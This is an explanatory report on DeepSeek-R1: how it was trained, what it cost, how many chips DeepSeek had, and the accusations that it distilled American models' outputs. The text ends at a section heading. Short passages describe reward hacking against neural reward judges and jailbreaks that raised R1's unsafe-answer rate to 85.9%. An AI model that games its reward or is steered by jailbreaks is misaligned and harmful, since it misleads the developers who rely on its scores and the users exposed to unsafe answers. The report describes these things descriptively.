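# Scrutiny of DeepSeek-R1: Training Cost, Distillation Allegations and Replications

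## What is DeepSeek-R1, and what did its makers disclose?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company in Hangzhou, released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes a step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question. In the trace it can try an approach, check the result and start again. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and sold access to it without releasing the model itself.

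DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, under the MIT licence, so anyone could download and modify them. According to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news story reprinted in Scientific American, R1 was the most downloaded open-weight model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. The US stock market fell sharply after R1's release suggested that a strong model might not need the most expensive hardware.

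The claim that R1 matched o1 rests on DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint that accompanied the release, reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2% for o1. R1 was slightly behind on competitive programming (a rating of 2,029 against 2,061) and further behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%). DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports instead of running o1 itself, because access from mainland China was difficult.

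The test problems may also have been in R1's training data. DeepSeek had deleted training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but that filter can miss paraphrases. The 2025 AIME was a cleaner test because its problems came out after DeepSeek had trained the model. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that R1 scored 75% on that exam and o1 scored 80%, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report that Nature published.

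After the release, people disputed how much the model had cost, whether DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and whether anyone else could reproduce it. All three disputes depend on how DeepSeek built R1 and how much of that process it disclosed.

### The training, step by step

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had finished in December 2024. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model only continues text. DeepSeek had already trained V3-Base further to make a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, which it also used to help develop R1.

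DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning (RL) directly to V3-Base. In RL, a model produces answers, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples of good reasoning. It used a short template with instructions to put the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags, and it calculated rewards with simple rules. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran solutions to programming problems against test cases. Answers that followed the format earned a second reward. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model under long training tends to find answers that such a judge scores highly even though they are wrong, a failure known as reward hacking.

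According to the preprint, R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over thousands of training steps, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. (The Nature version gives the final score as 77.9%.) But the traces were hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in a longer sequence of stages, again starting from V3-Base.

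1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled several solutions from R1-Zero for each of a few thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the reasoning and the summaries. The company then fine-tuned V3-Base on these traces. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
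2. **First RL stage.** The fine-tuned model went through RL on reasoning problems, much as R1-Zero had, with an added reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model that reward slightly lowered coding scores, and DeepSeek accepted the loss for the sake of legibility.
3. **Large-scale SFT.** From the resulting model DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Where a rule could not decide, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference solution. Another 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and the like, and came partly from the data behind DeepSeek-V3. The company then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it afresh on the whole set.
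4. **Final RL stage.** The last round mixed reasoning problems with general requests. For the general requests there is no correct answer to check, so DeepSeek did use neural reward models here, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and limited this kind of training to hundreds of steps. It had seen what happens otherwise: in one run the helpfulness reward kept climbing while performance on programming problems fell.

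DeepSeek later published scores for the model at each point in this sequence. In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 tests open-ended writing and question answering by having OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo pick the better of two responses.

| Model | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | First RL stage | 74.0% | 55.8% |
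| R1-Dev3 | Large-scale SFT | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Final RL stage | 79.8% | 87.6% |

On competition mathematics, R1's multi-stage pipeline gained less than two points over the plain RL used for R1-Zero, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad R1 did worse than R1-Zero (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra stages mainly made the model easier to read and use, though they also raised programming scores considerably. R1-Zero is the more informative model for the later disputes because it reached nearly the same mathematical level with no example traces. A critic who thinks the mathematical ability came from somewhere else therefore has to look mainly at V3-Base.

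### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

The RL method in all of these stages was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had proposed in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem, of which the first and last are right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about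 +1.7 and that of each wrong answer about −0.6: a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one.

Two brakes keep the model from lurching. Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each answer GRPO maximizes

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

Clipping removes any incentive to move ρ_i more than a small margin ε from 1 in the rewarded direction. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek periodically replaced with a newer copy.

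Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, estimates advantages using a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, that predicts the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of computation, and the prediction is difficult when the model may reverse its reasoning partway through. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with the others in its group. This mostly saves computation and tuning. When Guo and colleagues compared the methods on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning.

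With this formula, RL works only if the base model already gets some answers right. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, using the example of a model that makes 15 guesses, all wrong. This is consistent with DeepSeek's early results, which showed no meaningful improvement on the AIME with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and gains only with models of 32 billion and more. It is therefore fair to ask why V3-Base was already good enough for RL to work, and part of the dispute over OpenAI's data is about that question.

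### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The term comes up in two separate contexts in discussions of R1.

DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into six smaller models, which it released together with R1. It took existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family and fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 samples, without RL. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, whereas the same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of RL instead.

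Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models by training R1 on their outputs, which DeepSeek denies. The suspicion was understandable, since DeepSeek's own results show that training on a strong model's traces can produce good scores with relatively little compute. R1's training also used distillation from DeepSeek's own models, with cold-start traces from R1-Zero and later samples from an intermediate version of R1. The dispute is over whether DeepSeek used outputs from an OpenAI model as well.

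### From preprint to reviewed paper

The R1 report has three versions, and a claim about what DeepSeek disclosed may be true of only some of them.

| Version | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 22 January 2025 | Training stages, reward rules, GRPO formula, approximate size of the SFT set, benchmark scores |
| Nature paper with supplement | 17 September 2025 | In addition: compute and cost, counts of training data, a fuller cold-start method, a statement on OpenAI-generated text, a safety evaluation |
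| Revised preprint | 4 January 2026 | A rewritten main text with scores for each training stage, and appendices that repeat material from the supplement |

The supplement's data figures are its most useful addition for anyone who wants to rebuild the model. The RL prompts consisted of 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general requests. Of the 804,745 SFT samples, 395,285 were mathematics and 211,129 were code, while science and logic together made up only about 20,000. The supplement also gives the first figure for R1's training cost, $294,000 on top of the cost of V3-Base.

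DeepSeek also changed its account of the cold-start data, which bears on the distillation accusation. In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company listed several approaches it had "explored", including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but did not name the models. In the supplement, it named R1-Zero as the source of the traces and DeepSeek-V3 as the editor, though it still identified the model used for one round of rewriting only as "an LLM". The company stated that it had pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers that OpenAI's models had generated.

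The safety evaluation was also new. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 risky questions, R1 gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time. That rose to 85.9% when the testers wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. An external filter on DeepSeek's service cut the rate with jailbreaks to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer, but the downloadable weights don't include the filter.

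Much of this came out of peer review, in which independent specialists examine a manuscript before a journal accepts it. Scientific American described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through the process. The referees included Kambhampati and Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, who called the review "a very welcome precedent". In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used and added detail on safety. Their exchanges were published with the paper.

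The referees also got DeepSeek to tone down its language. The preprint highlighted an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupted its work on an algebra problem to write that it was having one, and presented this as a sign of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". In the supplement, DeepSeek is more restrained about R1. It explains that it chose the model's first-person style largely to please users, concedes that this style may invite unwarranted trust, and attributes R1's vivid traces mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". It still treats the growing number of words such as "wait" and "mistake" in R1-Zero's traces as evidence of reflection. Kambhampati, who is not persuaded, told Science News that the reward goes to every token of a successful answer, including dead ends, so a correct result is poor evidence that the steps before it helped produce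 it.

He was nonetheless glad of the review, in which he said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". A researcher in AI governance published a critical review of the study and explained it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The researcher felt some unease at seeing a company's model on the cover of Nature and asked what criteria should apply when such models appear as scientific achievements. One ordinary criterion is that readers can inspect the data. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, and readers have only the company's word for the sample counts and costs.

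## How much did R1 cost to train?

Estimates of R1's cost run from $294,000 to well over $1 billion, mostly because people were measuring different things. The smallest figure covers only the training that turned the base model into R1. The figure newspapers quoted most in January 2025, about $5.6 million, covers the training of V3. The largest is an outside estimate of everything DeepSeek and an affiliated hedge fund had spent on servers.

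### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The training ran on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the US restricted exports of its better ones. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so this figure is an estimate of what renting the GPUs would have cost, not a sum the company paid.

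The report states that the total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see what it contributes.) People who quoted the total seldom mentioned this caveat. The R1 preprint contained no cost figure, so the press often gave V3's cost as R1's.

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips, or about 41,000 GPU-hours. Generating the data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000 more. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero counts toward the cost of R1 because R1's cold-start traces came from it.

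Putting the two reports together gives the cost of all the final runs:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: further training into a chat model | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
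| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The work specific to R1 was about 5% of the total. Some news reports of the disclosure got this wrong. A Reuters story carried by CTV News gave the cost as $294,000 and the training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, but at $2 per chip-hour that comes to only $82,000, because the story left out the longer R1-Zero run. Scientific American reported that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, but its subheading gave $300,000 as DeepSeek's cost for the whole model.

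The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed rental price, so the GPU-hours are the better figure to check. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for comparable Chinese models. At those prices, the total in the table would be between $4.4 million and $8.8 million.

### Is the V3 figure plausible?

A rough check needs only the size of the model, the amount of training text and the speed of the chip. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes

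6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining. The H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion per second, so the chips would have been running at about 35% of peak, which is normal for a large training run.

DeepSeek engineers later published more detailed measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They reported that the 2,048-chip cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day at 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. (This operation rate is higher because it includes the operations V3 uses to relate each token to earlier ones.) At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which nearly matches the number in the V3 report. Both documents come from DeepSeek,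 but a made-up total would have had to be consistent with many other reported figures.

Outsiders reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, examined the claim in early 2025 and found no evidence of underreporting. It calculated that V3's training ran at 23% of the chip's higher peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the training. Its analyst thought the harder question was why the run had cost so much. Part of the reason is that V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many small networks of which only a few work on any given token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the chips must constantly exchange data, and the H800 has slower connections than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general scaling formula to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million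 GPU-hours. It priced them at only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computation.

The same design explains much of the low cost. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

The check rules out some claims. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 GPU-hours, for instance, each chip would have had to run at more than twice its 16-bit peak. But the check cannot confirm the inputs. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but DeepSeek is the only source for the number of tokens and hours. If the company had really trained on 30 trillion tokens for twice as long, the cost would have doubled and the numbers would still have been consistent. The check also cannot show how many earlier attempts DeepSeek made. The company's statement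 that it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state covers only the final run.

### Is $294,000 plausible for R1?

Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, Epoch AI estimated it from the preprint. Epoch multiplied the number of training steps (about 8,000) by the number of answers per step and the average length of an answer (about 4,000 tokens), and then by the operations needed to generate and learn from each token. The preprint did not give the number of answers per step, so Epoch used the figure from an earlier DeepSeek paper, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining. A second round of reinforcement learning might have doubled that, but each step might also have used fewer answers than assumed, so Epoch settled on $1 million for everything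 after V3.

Epoch's estimate is more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. The likely reason is the number of answers generated per training step, which Epoch had flagged as its greatest uncertainty. Epoch assumed 65,536, but DeepSeek's supplement describes a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, a smaller counterpart of R1-Zero, that used 512 per step (32 questions with 16 answers each).

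If R1-Zero used the same settings and Epoch's other assumptions hold, 101,000 GPU-hours was ample. The run would have needed only about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or some 13 trillion per second per chip, which is a little over 1% of the 16-bit peak. Denain and Wu put the usual range for RL at roughly 1% to 10%, so this is at the low end. RL leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle because it spends much of its time generating text one token after another.

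Two other comparisons also support DeepSeek's figures. Epoch calculated that generating R1-Zero's answers in sequence would take seven to eight days at the speed of DeepSeek's public service, close to the 198 hours (just over eight days) that DeepSeek reported. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained M1, a reasoning model of similar scale, with RL on 512 H800s for three weeks. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), this took about 258,000 GPU-hours and cost $0.53 million. That is less than twice R1's figure, but like R1's, it comes from the model's developer.

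### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Much of the early scepticism was about hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip until late 2024, and the US had banned its sale to China. Wang introduced the claim with "my understanding is" and offered no evidence.

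Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gave a more careful estimate in *DeepSeek Debates*. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and the weaker versions made for China. About 10,000 of these were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, by their estimate. The rest would presumably be H20s, which were still legal to export and are less suited to training, but they didn't say how many H20s DeepSeek already had. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs.

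These estimates cover what a whole company and its parent fund accumulated over years, and the detailed calculations are behind a paywall or in a commercial model. Some reports gave even higher GPU counts. The 60,000 GPUs reported in heise online's *DeepSeek* probably include 10,000 A100s, an older chip that High-Flyer bought in 2021, before the export controls.

Patel and colleagues also argued that the preprint omitted R1's compute because the number would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it admitted. The later disclosure is strong evidence against this. DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s, a quarter of the cluster it had already described in the V3 report, for a total of less than twelve days. DeepSeek chose the number and took eight months to publish it, which may leave some readers sceptical. But even if the true cost was Epoch's $1 million, that is 500,000 GPU-hours, which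 the known cluster of 2,048 chips could have supplied in about ten days, so RL on this scale did not require undisclosed GPUs.

The disclosure doesn't settle whether such a fleet existed, since a company may own 50,000 chips and train a model on 512 of them. The evidence is thin and contradictory. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had designed a network for up to 16,384 GPUs but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. They were describing only one cluster rather than all the chips DeepSeek could use. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, which the US did not ban until October 2023. Neither side published records, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek also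 acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments. CTV News called this the company's first admission that it owned any A100s.

### How much cheaper was it than American models?

In January 2025, many people compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. Dario Amodei objected in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this compares one training run with the budgets of entire companies. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend restrictions on selling chips to China. He nevertheless accepted the $6 million at face value, with the reservation that outsiders could not verify the number of tokens.

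He compared it instead with the training of his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said cost "a few $10M's". He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. Sonnet was by then nine to twelve months old, so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, and estimated that this difference accounted for another factor of two in cost. A model about eight times cheaper than the American ones of a year earlier would therefore be on trend, and he called V3 "on-trend at best".

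Comparing one training run with another is the right approach, but readers can't check the inputs. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost, and the factor of two is Amodei's own assessment of a rival's product. If he underrated V3, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend. Either way, the models' training costs differed severalfold, far less than a thousandfold.

Amodei was also right that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", as the $294,000 figure shows. His reasoning was that companies had only begun to apply RL to reasoning and that small amounts of compute still brought large gains. His claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US laboratories is weaker, because it rests on the reported 50,000 chips. He cited SemiAnalysis for that number, so his claim does not independently support the estimate.

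### What no published figure covers

*How DeepSeek Did It* lists the usual objections to the V3 total, which excludes salaries, data acquisition and annotation, failed runs and other research. The R1 total has the same gaps. The 5,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning data cover machine time but not the labor of the people who rewrote and checked the cold-start traces. DeepSeek tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model with the A100s before scaling up, but did not report the hours for those experiments. The cost table also omits the six distilled models and the long RL run on a Qwen model that DeepSeek compared them with.

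Neither report clearly accounts for the cost of training the models that DeepSeek used to prepare part of V3's fine-tuning data. These were an internal R1 model and specialist models for fields such as programming, according to the V3 paper, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's later training are not broken down to show whether they include this work. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave DeepSeek credit for reporting its hardware and its GPU-hours by stage, but none on the measure of compute that includes research and development.

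Spending at other companies gives a rough idea of how large that missing part may be. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research compute, using stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up about 23% of the total at MiniMax, 12% at Z.ai and 10% at OpenAI. If DeepSeek resembled them, its $5.87 million in final runs would imply between $26 million and $61 million in research compute for V3 and R1. This range is illustrative. It is based on only three companies and has wide margins of error, and DeepSeek may have been thriftier or more wasteful than any of them. The range also excludes salaries. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and mentioned alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates.

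### Which cost answers which question

| Question | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What did it take to turn V3-Base into R1? | $294,000 | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed rent |
| What did the final runs cost, starting from nothing? | About $5.9 million | DeepSeek's two totals added together |
| What would the chips for V3's cluster cost to buy? | About $40 million | 2,048 chips at the price implied by Amodei's rough $1 billion for 50,000 |
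| What did it cost to develop V3 and R1, including experiments and staff? | Unknown; perhaps $26–61 million for compute alone | Ratios at three other companies |
| What had DeepSeek and High-Flyer committed to computing as a whole? | About $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to run them | SemiAnalysis's estimate, workings unpublished |

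## Was R1 trained on OpenAI's outputs?

R1 almost certainly learned something from text that OpenAI's models wrote, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained such text. It is much less clear whether DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs on purpose and used them to teach R1 to reason. The accusation combines four claims:

- V3-Base absorbed ChatGPT's answers from the open web.
- DeepSeek put OpenAI outputs into the fine-tuning data for V3, and reused part of that data for R1.
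- DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning traces from OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek collected the outputs of American models to train the models it released after R1.

DeepSeek admits the first claim and denies copying traces. Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others, and much of the evidence that American companies and officials published in 2026 concerns later models.

### What the accusers have published

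Microsoft made the earliest known observations. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data*, published in January 2025, the company's security researchers noticed in autumn 2024 that people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek were taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets developers build on its models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources and did not specify the volume of data or the models involved.

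The timing fits, because DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1 a month later. But DeepSeek also had an ordinary reason to use OpenAI's models, which was benchmark testing. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports DeepSeek's own tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, on competition mathematics. Such testing seems unlikely to account for a "large amount" of data, but outsiders can't tell without a figure. If DeepSeek did train on the data, it could have used it in V3's fine-tuning set, R1's traces or both.

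David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that month that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, but gave no details. OpenAI was more careful, telling Bloomberg that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China went further. It said in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the press release for its investigation, that DeepSeek's model "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The full report made a slightly weaker claim, calling unlawful distillation "highly likely". It relied on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got round safeguards to extract reasoning outputs. OpenAI also said that the employees had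 used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.

OpenAI's statement is the most direct public accusation that DeepSeek took reasoning from OpenAI's models. The part about grading and filtering fits the claim about fine-tuning data better, since an OpenAI model could have influenced that data without generating any of it. But neither OpenAI nor the committee published logs, prompts or sample outputs that outsiders could check, so the committee's "highly likely" adds little support to OpenAI's own claim.

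OpenAI raised the subject again in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. In the passage TechInformed quoted, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories. The word "ongoing" suggests the memo was mainly about models after R1. OpenAI, Anthropic and US agencies have alleged that Chinese companies disguised their activity to get around limits on access.

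Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the first figure for DeepSeek alone. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek, under 1% of the more than 16 million it attributed to DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, combined. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through data attached to their requests. It said they had used Claude to grade answers for RL, to write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, and to set out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

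If this is right, people at DeepSeek sought and obtained reasoning traces from an American model. But the traces came from Claude, and Anthropic gave no dates and named no DeepSeek model, so this is not evidence that R1 learned from OpenAI. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they mattered, since 150,000 is less than a fifth of R1's 804,745 fine-tuning samples but many times the few thousand traces in its cold-start data. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken no position on the distillation reports when he wrote an essay on DeepSeek a year earlier.

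### The US agencies' list of models

The White House addressed the subject in a memo in April 2026, and the House held a hearing that month. The government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, and they named R1 and V3.

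The agencies' details fit the original R1 poorly. They listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. At least nine, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. Three of them came out after the stated period: Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025 and an updated R1 in May, so the agencies may have meant those versions, or they may have treated several campaigns as one. For the original R1, the only plausible sources on the list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini". The list does not include o1, the OpenAI model whose reasoning R1 supposedly copied.

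The agencies also listed the abilities that DeepSeek had extracted. Most are ordinary assistant skills, such as legal work, question answering, coaching and creative writing. The closest to a reasoning trace is writing from step-by-step drafts. The list omits mathematics, which the agencies do include in their account of Moonshot. The list therefore points more to the general part of the fine-tuning data than to R1's mathematical reasoning.

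The agencies described the scale as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six Chinese companies combined and gave no separate figure for DeepSeek. They may hold evidence that they cannot publish, but readers cannot assess it.

They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But all of R1's fine-tuning samples total about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost only about $43,000 at GPT-4o's late-2024 list price of $10 per million output tokens. Any large saving would have come from research DeepSeek did not have to do, which is much harder to price.

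Reports from October 2026 concern a much later model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), the DeepSeek model that benefited was V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cautioned that the allegations came largely from anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence supported them. Even if true, the allegations show only what DeepSeek was doing 21 months after it released R1.

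### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during the peer review of the Nature paper. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

In the supplement, the company wrote that it had put no synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training) into V3-Base's pretraining. However, it said it had noticed that some web pages contained "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. It added that it "did not intentionally include" OpenAI-generated data in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data. The company thus denied deliberately buying or collecting OpenAI outputs for that phase, but did not deny that a web crawl might have picked up many of them.

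The admission matters because RL depends on what the base model can already do. DeepSeek explains that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which let it produce plausible attempts for RL to select from. Some of R1's ability therefore comes from worked solutions on the web. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how many of those solutions ChatGPT wrote, and DeepSeek may not know either.

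According to the supplement, R1-Zero produced the traces in the cold-start data and V3 edited them. The preprint's description is vaguer but consistent with this. A reader could take its phrase "directly prompting models" to mean o1 or GPT-4o, but the same sentence also mentions collecting readable outputs from R1-Zero. DeepSeek also used V3 to write short responses to very simple sums, and its older model DeepSeek-V2.5 to write test cases for programming problems.

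DeepSeek has not named the model that rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style. Nothing published shows that it was an OpenAI model, but if it was, R1 could have picked up some of OpenAI's style even though the reasoning came from R1-Zero.

The larger gap is in the roughly 200,000 general samples, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek does not trace that data further in the supplement, but it had said in the V3 technical report that V2.5 wrote the responses for tasks such as creative writing and simple questions, and that people checked them. V2.5's own fine-tuning data might have included OpenAI outputs, a possibility that DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples doesn't cover.

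### A model from before o1

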